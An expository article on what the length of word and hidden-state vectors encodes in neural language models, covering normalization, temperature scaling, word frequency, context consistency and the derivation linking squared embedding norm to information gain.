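# Vector norm as a carrier of word frequency, informativeness and prediction confidence

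## Vector length, logits and confidence: the background

Neural networks represent words, passages of text and images as vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The arrow's length is the vector's norm. Most research on what these vectors mean concerns their direction. Words with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, and pushing a language model's internal vectors in a particular direction can make its output more positive or more truthful. The norm has received less attention, though it differs a good deal from word to word. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) cites findings going back to 2015 that proper nouns have longer vectors than function words such as "the" and "of". Researchers have also linked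 the norm to word frequency and to the confidence of a network's predictions.

For a vector $x$ with $d$ components, the norm is

$$\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2}.$$

Dividing a vector $x$ by its norm gives a vector $\hat{x}$ of length 1 that keeps only the direction of $x$, so $x = \|x\|\,\hat{x}$. For example, (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), while (6, 8) has the same direction and norm 10.

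Networks compare vectors mostly by the dot product, which multiplies matching components and adds up the results:

$$a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i = \|a\|\,\|b\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two arrows. If $a$ doubles in length, its dot product with every other vector doubles too. (Cosine similarity, the usual measure of likeness between word vectors, keeps only $\cos\theta$.) So length enters a network's arithmetic by default, and it drops out only where a designer has put in a step that removes it.

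### From a word to a prediction

A static word embedding gives each word one vector, which is the same in every sentence. The best-known method for producing these vectors is word2vec. Its most relevant version here is skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), which learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. SGNS applies a logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-a \cdot b})$, to the dot product of two vectors $a$ and $b$ without normalizing their lengths. A longer word vector therefore gives more extreme probabilities, other things equal.

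Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each token position at each layer, called a hidden state. Unlike a static embedding, it depends on the context. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the hidden state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, known as the residual stream:

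$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ brings in from other positions, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what the same layer computes at this position alone. Longer vectors affect the sum more than shorter ones. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven language models and found that the norm of the sum tended to rise with depth and varied widely between tokens.

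After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the hidden state. The unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, then turns the result into scores called logits. In GPT-2 Small this takes a vector of 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. If $y$ is the normalized hidden state and $w_i$ is the row for token $i$, the logit is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot y = \|w_i\|\,\|y\|\cos\theta_i.$$

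Of the two lengths in this formula, $\|y\|$ is a factor in every logit, while $\|w_i\|$ is specific to one token and can move that token up or down the ranking.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Only differences between logits count here. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, but multiplying every logit by the same number does.

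### Multiplying every logit by one factor

The entropy of a distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. As an example, we can compare three sets of logits for a three-token vocabulary: (2, 1, 0), the same logits doubled to (4, 2, 0), and the original logits halved to (1, 0.5, 0).

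| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |

The tokens keep the same order in every row, with the first most likely, but the size of its lead changes. With the original logits, the first token is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the second; when the logits are doubled, it is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely.

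This is the effect of temperature, the setting that users of language models adjust to make output more or less random. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write the common factor as $\beta$ and call it the inverse temperature, so doubling the logits is the same as halving the temperature. As $\beta$ approaches zero the probabilities approach equality, and as it grows without limit the top token takes everything (if there is no tie). Entropy moves steadily between these extremes, which takes only a few lines to see. Let $Z = \sum_j e^{\beta z_j}$. The first derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is the mean logit under the current probabilities, and the second derivative is the variance of the logits. Since $H = \log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$,

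$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z) \le 0.$$

Unless all the logits are equal, a larger factor always means lower entropy.

That holds for a single prediction, but Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common belief that a higher temperature also makes whole generated texts more diverse. Temperature scaling is better established for classifiers, where it is useful in practice. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied it to overconfident networks, raising the entropy of their outputs without changing the predicted class.

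The final normalization is applied to the last hidden state before the unembedding matrix. Without it, the norm of the hidden state would multiply every logit, so a longer vector in the same direction would give a more confident prediction.

### What normalization removes

Transformers mostly use one of two normalizations. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's components from each component and divides by their standard deviation:

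$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}} + b.$$

RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper substitute, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The gain $g$ and bias $b$ are vectors the model learns in training, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm, while the Llama models use RMSNorm.

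Subtracting the mean removes whatever part of $x$ lies along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). The division then sets the length of what remains to $\sqrt{d}$, as derived in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023). Ignoring gain, bias and $\epsilon$, LayerNorm turns (4, 2, 0), (8, 4, 0) and (5, 3, 1) all into (1.22, 0, −1.22). RMSNorm turns the first two into (1.55, 0.77, 0) but gives a different result for (5, 3, 1), because it removes only length. In practice the difference may be small, since Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states have on average almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), even in models trained with RMSNorm.

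The learned gain cannot restore the original length, because the gain is the same for every token, while the length that the division removed was different for each. Gupta and colleagues call the operation irreversible for this reason. Output lengths still vary somewhat, since the gain stretches some components more than others and turns the sphere of outputs into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves for RMSNorm. But where a vector lands on the ellipsoid depends on its original direction. The original length affects the output only through $\epsilon$. In the one-line formula of *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024), $\epsilon$ is added to the squared length in the denominator, so a very short vector comes out shorter than the rest. This hardly matters for hidden states of ordinary size.

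So doubling the whole last hidden state leaves the logits practically unchanged, but lengthening only one part of it shrinks the other parts after normalization. For example, RMSNorm turns (4, 2, 0) into (1.55, 0.77, 0) and (4, 2, 4) into (1.15, 0.58, 1.15). The first two components shrink by a quarter, even though their values before normalization are the same. Entropy neurons, a kind of last-layer neuron, change a model's confidence in this way.

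### Frequency, self-information, information gain and confidence

Claims about norms often slide between four quantities that tend to move together.

Frequency is how often a word occurs in a corpus. The frequencies of all words, without regard to context, make up the unigram distribution. A word's self-information is the negative logarithm of its probability under this distribution, $-\log p(w)$. It is about 6.9 nats for a word that makes up one token in a thousand, and 13.8 for one in a million. Since self-information is just log frequency with the sign reversed, finding that norm tracks self-information is the same as finding that it tracks log frequency, and shows nothing further about meaning.

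Information gain depends on the company a word keeps. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

A word's information gain measures how much $P$, the distribution of words found near it, differs from $Q$, the unigram distribution. If "Angeles" and "meanwhile" occur equally often in a corpus, they have the same self-information. But "Angeles" has a much larger information gain, because "Los" appears next to nearly every "Angeles", while almost any word can appear near "meanwhile".

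Confidence is a property of a single prediction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the entropy of the model's output. Low entropy means high confidence, though a confident prediction can still be wrong.

Oyama and colleagues extend information gain to predictions, defining it as the KL divergence of a model's output from the unigram distribution. This differs from confidence, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the unigram distribution over three tokens is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). If a model outputs this same distribution, the context has not changed its prediction, so the information gain is zero, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. A model that gives each token a probability of one third is less confident, with an entropy of 1.10 nats, but its information gain is higher, at 0.31 nats.

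### Correlation, readability and use

If longer hidden states go with more confident predictions, this could mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The relation between a word vector's norm and its information gain could be a correlation, in which the two rise and fall together over many tokens. A third quantity may explain it, and for word vectors the usual candidate is frequency. A finite corpus contains few examples of a rare word's neighbours, which inflates the estimate of its information gain, and Oyama and colleagues find that frequency also biases the norm. Part of the agreement between norm and information gain could therefore come from word counts alone, so they correct both for frequency before using them to distinguish kinds of words.

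A property is readable from the norm if someone who has only the norm of a new vector can predict the property better than chance, and ideally better than they could from word frequency alone. A correlation can be real but too weak for that. Researchers test readability with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven language models. They trained one probe on raw hidden states, one on hidden states scaled to length 1, and one on the norm alone. The probes on scaled states did about as well as the probes on raw states, while the norm-only probes stayed near chance, so these properties are encoded in the vectors' direction rather than their length.

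The third claim is that the network uses the norm, meaning that later computation depends on it in a way that carries the property into the output. A successful probe cannot establish this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a hidden state can contain leftover information that no later step uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which removing a property that probes could read easily did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

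Internal vectors can also affect a network's output when probes decode them poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects, copying internal vectors from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the vectors at object positions, yet copying those vectors flipped the network's answer. In the final layers, probe accuracy at the same positions passed 90%, but copying had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing features that both a probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output substantially more than removing features that only the probe relied on. Probes therefore do find some features that affect the output, but they don't show which ones.

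Showing that a model uses vector length requires intervening on it, and even then the results are hard to interpret. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, changed either the length or the direction of hidden states in Pythia-410M, moving the vector the same distance each time. Small changes in direction raised the prediction loss up to 43 times as much as changes in length. But changing length did more harm to subject–verb agreement. At a displacement of 5, it cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing direction cut it only to 87.9%. Models with RMSNorm showed a different pattern. Length clearly has effects in Pythia, but scaling the residual stream halfway through a network also changes the weight of everything written before that point relative to everything written after it. This could hurt performance even if no part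 of the network treats length as a signal about grammar.

When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated hidden states strongly toward a concept, also lengthening them by up to 20% reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of up to 1.8 compared with keeping the length fixed. The strength of the concept in the output barely changed. So a vector's norm can affect how fluently a model writes even if it reveals nothing about sentiment.

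Stolfo and colleagues ran a cleaner test that isolates the path through which the norm would have to act. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value twice, once letting the denominator of the final normalization change as a result and once holding it fixed. Any difference between the two results must come from the change in that denominator.

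## Word frequency and consistent use lengthen a static word vector

Before neural networks, researchers built word vectors by counting. Each component of a word's vector was the number of times a particular other word appeared near it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives counts from Wikipedia for three words and three of their possible neighbours. The last column, added here, gives the length of each vector.

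| Word | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 | 442 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 | 2,371 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 | 5,188 |

The vectors for "digital" and "information" point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.996, but the second is more than twice as long because its counts are higher. If $N$ is the sum of a word's counts and $p_i$ is the share that falls on neighbour $i$, the length is

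$$\|x\| = N\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The square root is larger for a word that occurs mostly with a few neighbours, so consistent use has some effect even here. But $N$ can differ between words by a factor of a hundred thousand or more, so frequency affects vector length far more than consistency does, and frequent words have long vectors. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) notes that even two synonyms can have vectors of very different lengths for this reason.

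Word2vec's SGNS starts each word with a random vector, then repeatedly moves it toward the vectors of words that appear near it in the text and away from those of a few randomly drawn words. Because this process doesn't add up counts, it isn't obvious how long a frequent word's vector should be. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) states that frequent words have longer vectors because training updates them more often. On a word2vec discussion forum, some users held that length reflected only frequency, while others thought it also reflected how similar a word's contexts were to one another.

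### The months of the year in physics abstracts

In *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, Schakel and Wilson (2015) trained SGNS vectors with 100 components on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 papers in theoretical high-energy physics, about 3.2 million tokens. The names of the months were a useful test of the effect of frequency. In these abstracts a month nearly always gives the date of a school or conference where the author presented the paper, so the months appear in much the same contexts but at different frequencies. The exception is "may", which is also a verb and looks identical to the month because the researchers converted all text to lower case.

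| Month | Occurrences | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| october | 11 | 3.83 |
| april | 13 | 4.07 |
| february | 15 | 4.19 |
| november | 15 | 4.35 |
| january | 16 | 4.16 |
| december | 17 | 4.39 |
| august | 31 | 5.10 |
| march | 37 | 4.90 |
| september | 51 | 5.54 |
| july | 54 | 5.54 |
| june | 73 | 5.95 |
| may | 2,229 | 2.23 |

Without "may", the words' order by frequency nearly matches their order by vector length, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But length grows much more slowly with frequency than it does in count vectors. For example, "june" is 6.6 times as frequent as "october", but its vector is only 55% longer.

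"May" is by far the most frequent word in the table and has the shortest vector. If the month of May comes up about as often as June, roughly 97% of the occurrences of "may" are the verb, which can appear in a sentence about almost anything. Schakel and Wilson attribute the short vector to each context moving it in its own direction during training. The final vector is roughly a weighted average, and an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves.

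High frequency by itself doesn't make a vector this short. "Holes", as in "black holes", occurs 2,465 times in the same corpus and has length 3.41. "Solutions" and "show" occur 7,129 and 7,125 times, and their lengths are 2.49 and 1.87. (Physicists write "we show that" about every topic in the field.)

Stop words, the very common words that text-processing programs often remove, are the extreme case. "The" occurs 257,866 times, and its vector has length 1.49. The vector for "of" has length 1.51, and the vector for the comma, which the program treated as a word, has length 1.41. Averaging all the word vectors in the vocabulary gives a vector of length 1.37, only slightly shorter than the vector for "the".

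A lack of updates cannot explain why the vectors for "the" and "may" are short. Schakel and Wilson trained with sub-sampling, a word2vec option that randomly skips many occurrences of very frequent words, so "the" received fewer updates than its count suggests. But by word2vec's standard formula, about 9,000 occurrences of "the" and more than 800 of "may" would remain, still far more than the 73 for "june".

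### Luhn's idea of word significance

Schakel and Wilson presented vector length as a measure of a word's significance. The idea of measuring a word's significance goes back to the IBM researcher Hans P. Luhn. *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958) described his computer program, which scored an article's words and then its sentences by word frequency and distribution, and printed the highest-scoring sentences as an "auto-abstract". Luhn assumed that the words that best reveal an article's content lie in the middle of the frequency range, so he set aside those that were too common or too rare.

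Function words and content words can have the same frequency, so frequency alone can't always distinguish them, but vector length can help. When Schakel and Wilson plotted length against frequency, function words and verbs lay in a band of short vectors, while nouns and adjectives covered almost the whole range. Proper nouns separated clearly from function words once both were frequent enough. Schakel and Wilson therefore proposed using length together with frequency rather than in place of it.

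They also saw support for another of Luhn's ideas, that words are more significant the more often they appear together in a sentence. The three longest vectors in the corpus belong to "school" (5.97), "june" (5.95) and "conference" (5.89), which do often appear together. But these words record where and when somebody gave a talk, and a reader learns nothing about the physics from them. "Theory", the most frequent content word in the corpus, has a length of only 1.90. Among frequent words, the longest vectors tend to belong to topics at the edge of the field, such as "inflation" and "sitter" (from "de Sitter"), both from general relativity. So words with long vectors have distinctive contexts, but they are not always the words that matter most to a text.

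### Changing frequency alone

Eleven month names, none with more than 73 occurrences, are thin evidence, and their contexts are only roughly alike. In a follow-up, *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) edited the training text so that they could vary a word's frequency and the consistency of its use separately. They used 482 million words of Wikipedia and turned sub-sampling off. They also switched from skip-gram, which predicts a word's neighbours from the word, to CBOW, the other version of word2vec, which predicts the word from its neighbours.

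To vary frequency, Wilson and Schakel replaced each occurrence of a word with a randomly chosen made-up word, or pseudoword. For example, "cat" would become CAT_1 with a probability of about one half, CAT_2 with a probability of one quarter, CAT_3 with one eighth, and so on. Because the choice is random, all the pseudowords appear in roughly the same contexts as "cat" did, and each is about half as frequent as the one before. They did this for "the" and for eight randomly chosen words, including "lawsuit", "mercury" and "protestant". Pseudowords with fewer than 128 occurrences were excluded, which left six for "protestant" and 18 for "the". Those for "the" ranged in frequency from about 19 million occurrences down to about 145.

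Within each family, the more frequent pseudowords had longer vectors, and Wilson and Schakel describe the relation as approximately linear. Because the contexts were the same throughout a family, this shows that frequency affects length directly. The slope differed from word to word, but the lines for different words rarely crossed, so a word with a longer vector than another at one frequency usually kept its lead at other frequencies. Something besides frequency must set that order. (The direction of the vectors also shifted gradually with frequency, so length is not the only place where frequency leaves a trace.)

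They then scattered a meaningless token, VOID, at random through the text until it made up 0.5% of all words, about 2.4 million occurrences, and split it into pseudowords in the same way. The vectors of the six most frequent pseudowords all had a length of about 2.5 and pointed in about the same direction, although the first pseudoword was 32 times as frequent as the sixth. Extra occurrences lengthened the vectors of ordinary words but not those of VOID. Frequency seems to lengthen a vector only when the word's occurrences have something in common that training can pick up.

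The rarer VOID pseudowords, from the seventh on, pointed in unrelated directions, and Wilson and Schakel left them out of the analysis, although the seventh still occurred about 19,000 times. A word that can appear anywhere needs many examples before its vector stabilizes, because they have to cover every kind of context.

### Changing consistency alone

The second experiment held frequency fixed and made the contexts less consistent. Wilson and Schakel took eight other words, among them "dying", "bridges" and "community", and replaced each with seven pseudowords. They gave each pseudoword a different share of the word's genuine occurrences, then scattered extra copies at random through the corpus until all seven were equally frequent. If "cat" occurs 1,000 times, the family looks like this:

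| Pseudoword | Genuine occurrences | Random occurrences | Share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT_1 | 286 | 0 | 0 |
| CAT_2 | 238 | 48 | 1/6 |
| CAT_3 | 190 | 95 | 1/3 |
| CAT_4 | 143 | 143 | 1/2 |
| CAT_5 | 95 | 190 | 2/3 |
| CAT_6 | 48 | 238 | 5/6 |
| CAT_7 | 0 | 286 | 1 |

As the share of noise rose, the vectors became shorter, again roughly linearly, with a slope that depended on the word. Even pseudowords with a good deal of noise pointed in roughly the same direction as the clean one, and only the last, which was pure noise, was nearly perpendicular to it. So the direction of a partly noisy word's vector still reflects the word's original contexts, while the length reflects how diluted they are. Wilson and Schakel suggest using length to measure how free a word's contexts are from noise, among words of similar frequency.

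Together the two experiments indicate that frequency lengthens a word's vector and inconsistent contexts shorten it. The evidence is good but narrow, because it comes from 17 real words and one artificial one, with a single set of training options. Wilson and Schakel proposed repeating the work with skip-gram, the method behind the physics vectors, but did not do so. Word2vec also learns a second vector for every word, which users normally discard, and these second vectors behaved very differently.

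Random noise is also an imperfect model of a word like "may", because the verb's contexts have their own regularities and need not affect a vector as random text does. Wilson and Schakel suggested mixing the contexts of two real words in varying proportions, which would better approximate a word with several senses.

### Why a plot of length against frequency mixes the two

In ordinary text the two factors are tied together. A rare word tends to turn up in one kind of passage, while a word can hardly become very frequent unless it fits many. Suppose a word's length $L$ depends on its frequency $f$ and on the consistency $c$ of its contexts. Moving along the frequency axis of a plot changes both:

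$$\frac{dL}{d\log f} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log f} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial c}\,\frac{dc}{d\log f}.$$

The first term, the effect isolated by the pseudowords, is positive. The second is negative because consistency lengthens a vector but tends to fall as frequency rises. The slope of the plot is the sum of the two terms, so it can have either sign.

In the physics corpus, Schakel and Wilson found that vector length rose with word frequency up to about 30 occurrences, then fell through to the stop words and punctuation marks. The correlation between frequency and length is therefore positive among rare words and negative among common ones, so a single correlation over the whole vocabulary depends on how many words of each kind it includes.

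This may explain some of the disagreement in later research. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) summarizes earlier findings as showing that frequent tokens have much shorter vectors than rare ones. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) also finds shorter vectors for more frequent words, but its sample is the 10,000 most frequent words of a corpus, where the two-factor account predicts that vector length falls as frequency rises. Proper nouns had the longest vectors in that sample too.

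Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that early in the training of the language model OLMo-1B, the lengths of the rows in its unembedding matrix rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell. Its input token vectors showed no such pattern, and their lengths had barely changed from their starting values. The curve is similar to word2vec's but may have a different cause, because a language model trains differently.

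It is possible to build word vectors in which frequency alone sets the length. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, start from a model of text in which a topic vector $c$ drifts slowly at random, and the probability of each word $w$ is proportional to $e^{c \cdot v_w}$. Over all topic directions, $c \cdot v_w$ is close to normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\|v_w\|^2/d$. The average of $e^X$ for such a variable is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which gives

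$$\log p(w) \approx \frac{\|v_w\|^2}{2d} - \log Z,$$

where $Z$ is nearly constant. Squared length should therefore rise in a straight line with log frequency. For vectors that Arora and colleagues trained to fit this model, the correlation was 0.75, but it was much weaker for other kinds of word vectors, which they put down to the extra free parameters of the other methods.

Stop words suggest another reason. In this model, a frequent word must have a long vector, which also makes its probability vary widely between topics. But "the" is frequent in every topic, and SGNS gives it one of the shortest vectors in the physics corpus, although the formula predicts the longest.

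Comparing words by vector length therefore requires holding frequency roughly fixed or correcting for it. We also need a definition of consistency that works on unedited text, where nobody has controlled the share of noise. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira define it using information gain.

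## Squared length as the information a word gives about its context

If $p(w'|w)$ is the share of $w'$ among the words near $w$, and $p(w')$ is its share of the whole corpus, the information gain of $w$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w'|w)\,\log\frac{p(w'|w)}{p(w')}.$$

The information a word gives about its context can be computed from counts in ordinary text alone. Oyama and colleagues computed it for text8, an English corpus of 17 million tokens, treating all words within ten positions as neighbours. "The", "in" and "and" had the lowest values, 0.04 nats each, so a reader who sees "the" learns almost nothing about the words around it. "Dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, and "stenella", a genus of dolphins, were among the highest, at 10.31 and 10.24 nats.

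Oyama and colleagues derive that the squared length of a word's SGNS vector, after a particular centring and rescaling, should be about twice the word's information gain. The derivation depends on several assumptions, some of which hold better than others.

### What SGNS learns if training succeeds

Besides a word's usual vector $u_w$, SGNS learns a context vector $v_w$, which represents the word when it appears as a neighbour. For each real pair of neighbours $(w, w')$, training also pairs $w$ with $\nu$ words drawn from a noise distribution $q$. In word2vec, $q$ is proportional to the unigram probability raised to the power 3/4. The model learns to estimate how likely each pair is to be real.

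For a given $w$ and $w'$, real pairs turn up in proportion to $p(w'|w)$ and noise pairs in proportion to $\nu q(w')$, so the correct odds that the pair is real are the ratio of the two. SGNS applies the logistic function to the dot product, which makes its own odds $e^{u_w \cdot v_{w'}}$. If training succeeds, these match the correct odds:

$$p(w'|w) = \nu\, q(w')\, e^{u_w \cdot v_{w'}}.$$

Suppose $\nu = 5$ and a neighbour appears near $w$ 50 times as often as it would under the noise distribution. The odds are then 10 to 1, and the dot product should be $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

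The first assumption, that this equation holds for every pair of words, cannot be met in practice. The text8 vocabulary has 254,000 words, which form about 65 billion pairs, and the model has to fit them all with 300 numbers per vector. For a pair that never occurs, the dot product would have to be minus infinity. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) measured the shortfall on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. With five noise words per real pair, the training objective missed its optimal value by 39% with 100-component vectors, 36% with 500 components and 7% with 1,000.

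### From dot products to a squared distance

The next step is to let any vector $u$, whether or not it belongs to a word, define a distribution over neighbours:

$$p(w'|u) = q(w')\,e^{u \cdot v_{w'} - \psi(u)}, \qquad \psi(u) = \log \sum_{w'} q(w')\,e^{u \cdot v_{w'}}.$$

The function $\psi$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the SGNS optimum it equals $-\log \nu$ for every word vector, which gives back the previous equation. Statisticians call a set of distributions of this form an exponential family. (The softmax output of a language model has the same form, so Oyama and colleagues extend the derivation to hidden states.)

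In an exponential family, the first derivative of $\psi$, $\eta(u)$, is the average context vector under $p(\cdot|u)$. The second derivative, $G(u)$, is the covariance matrix of the context vectors, which measures how much they vary in each direction.

For two vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$, the log ratio of the probabilities of $w'$ is $(u_1 - u_2)\cdot v_{w'} - \psi(u_1) + \psi(u_2)$. Averaging this under the first distribution gives the exact KL divergence:

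$$D_{\text{KL}}(p(\cdot|u_1)\,\|\,p(\cdot|u_2)) = (u_1-u_2)\cdot\eta(u_1) - \psi(u_1) + \psi(u_2).$$

Now expand $\psi(u_2)$ around $u_1$ to second order:

$$\psi(u_2) \approx \psi(u_1) + (u_2-u_1)\cdot\eta(u_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_2-u_1)^\top G(u_1)\,(u_2-u_1).$$

Substituting this into the line above cancels everything except the last term, so

$$2\,D_{\text{KL}} \approx (u_1-u_2)^\top G\,(u_1-u_2).$$

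KL divergence therefore behaves like a squared distance between vectors that are close together. The neglected terms grow with the cube of the distance, so computing $G$ from $u_1$ or from $u_2$ gives the same result to second order.

To get information gain, let $u_1$ be the word vector $u_w$, and let $u_2$ be a vector $u_0$ whose distribution is the unigram distribution. This assumes that such a vector exists, which is plausible because words like "the" come so close to it. The matrix is then

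$$G = \sum_{w'} p(w')\,(v_{w'}-\bar v)(v_{w'}-\bar v)^\top,$$

where $\bar v$ is the frequency-weighted average of the context vectors.

Training does not produce $u_0$, so Oyama and colleagues replace it with $\bar u$, the frequency-weighted average of the word vectors. Their justification treats the components of the vectors as independent random quantities. Under that assumption, the relative error from the replacement shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of components. The result is

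$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w) \approx \|\tilde u_w\|^2, \qquad \tilde u_w = G^{1/2}(u_w - \bar u).$$

Multiplying by $G^{1/2}$ gives more weight to directions in which the context vectors vary a lot. If the context vectors did not vary in some direction, moving the word vector in that direction would change every dot product by the same amount, so the probabilities would stay the same. Length in that direction therefore carries no information about neighbouring words, and the transformation removes it.

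### A vocabulary of two words

A small example shows where the approximation fails. Suppose there are two possible neighbours, with context vectors +1 and −1, and each has probability one half under both the unigram and noise distributions. A word vector is a single number $u$. The baseline $u_0$ is 0 and $G$ is 1, so the transformed squared length is $u^2$. The exact information gain is $u \tanh u - \log \cosh u$.

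| $u$ | Neighbour probabilities | Exact 2KL | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 3.0 | 0.998, 0.002 | 1.35 | 9.00 |

At $u = 0.5$ the squared length $u^2$ is about 13% too high, and at $u = 1.5$ it is more than twice the right value. The information gain has a ceiling here, because there is little left to learn once one neighbour is nearly certain, while $u^2$ has no limit. The ceiling is far higher for a real vocabulary, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that the squared length is accurate for a word like "stenella", whose neighbours look nothing like the corpus as a whole.

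Close to the baseline, the theory does explain why vectors shortened roughly in a straight line when Wilson and Schakel diluted a word's contexts with random ones. For small departures from the baseline,

$$p(w'|u) \approx p(w')\left[1 + (u-u_0)\cdot(v_{w'}-\bar v)\right].$$

If a share $\lambda$ of a word's occurrences is random, its neighbour distribution moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the unigram distribution. To match it, $u - u_0$ must shrink by the factor $1-\lambda$ without changing direction. A word with only random contexts should end up at $u_0$ however often it occurs, and the common VOID pseudowords did share one length and one direction. (Wilson and Schakel used CBOW, which the derivation does not strictly cover.)

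### Raw length and transformed length

Most researchers measure the raw length, $\|u_w\|$, which is measured from zero instead of the baseline and weights every direction equally. Its square is proportional to information gain only if the baseline lies near zero and $G$ is about the same in all directions.

The SGNS objective does not ensure this. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) points out that the objective depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. These dot products stay the same if we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by the inverse transpose of $A$. For example, doubling the word vectors and halving the context vectors quadruples every word's raw squared length without changing the value of the objective. If $A$ stretches only one direction, it lengthens some word vectors more than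 others and can change which of two words has the longer vector.

The transformed length avoids this problem, because $G$ changes in a way that exactly offsets the change in the word vectors:

$$(Au)^\top (A^{-\top} G A^{-1})(Au) = u^\top G u.$$

The same freedom can also change cosine similarity. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) shows that cosine similarity stays fixed only when $A$ is a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling. So if raw length tracks information gain, part of the reason must be how word2vec's training arrives at one solution out of many.

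### Tests on text8

Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional SGNS vectors on text8 for 100 passes through the corpus. They fitted straight lines to the 1,820 words with more than 1,000 occurrences, because both quantities are unstable for rarer words. Even without the transformation, the line fit closely, with a slope of 0.048 and an $R^2$ (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 0.831.

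The theory predicts a slope of 1 for transformed vectors. Oyama and colleagues found a slope of 0.909 when they estimated the baseline from the vectors for "the", "of" and "and", and 1.384 when they used the average vector $\bar u$ instead. They take both results as support, and both slopes are far nearer to 1 than the raw slope is. But 1.384 is 38% too high, and the relative error of this step should be on the order of $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 6%. The components of real word vectors are probably not as independent as the proof requires.

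The frequent words used in these fits are also the ones that best suit the theory. They tend to have small information gains, so they lie near the baseline, where the second-order expansion is most accurate.

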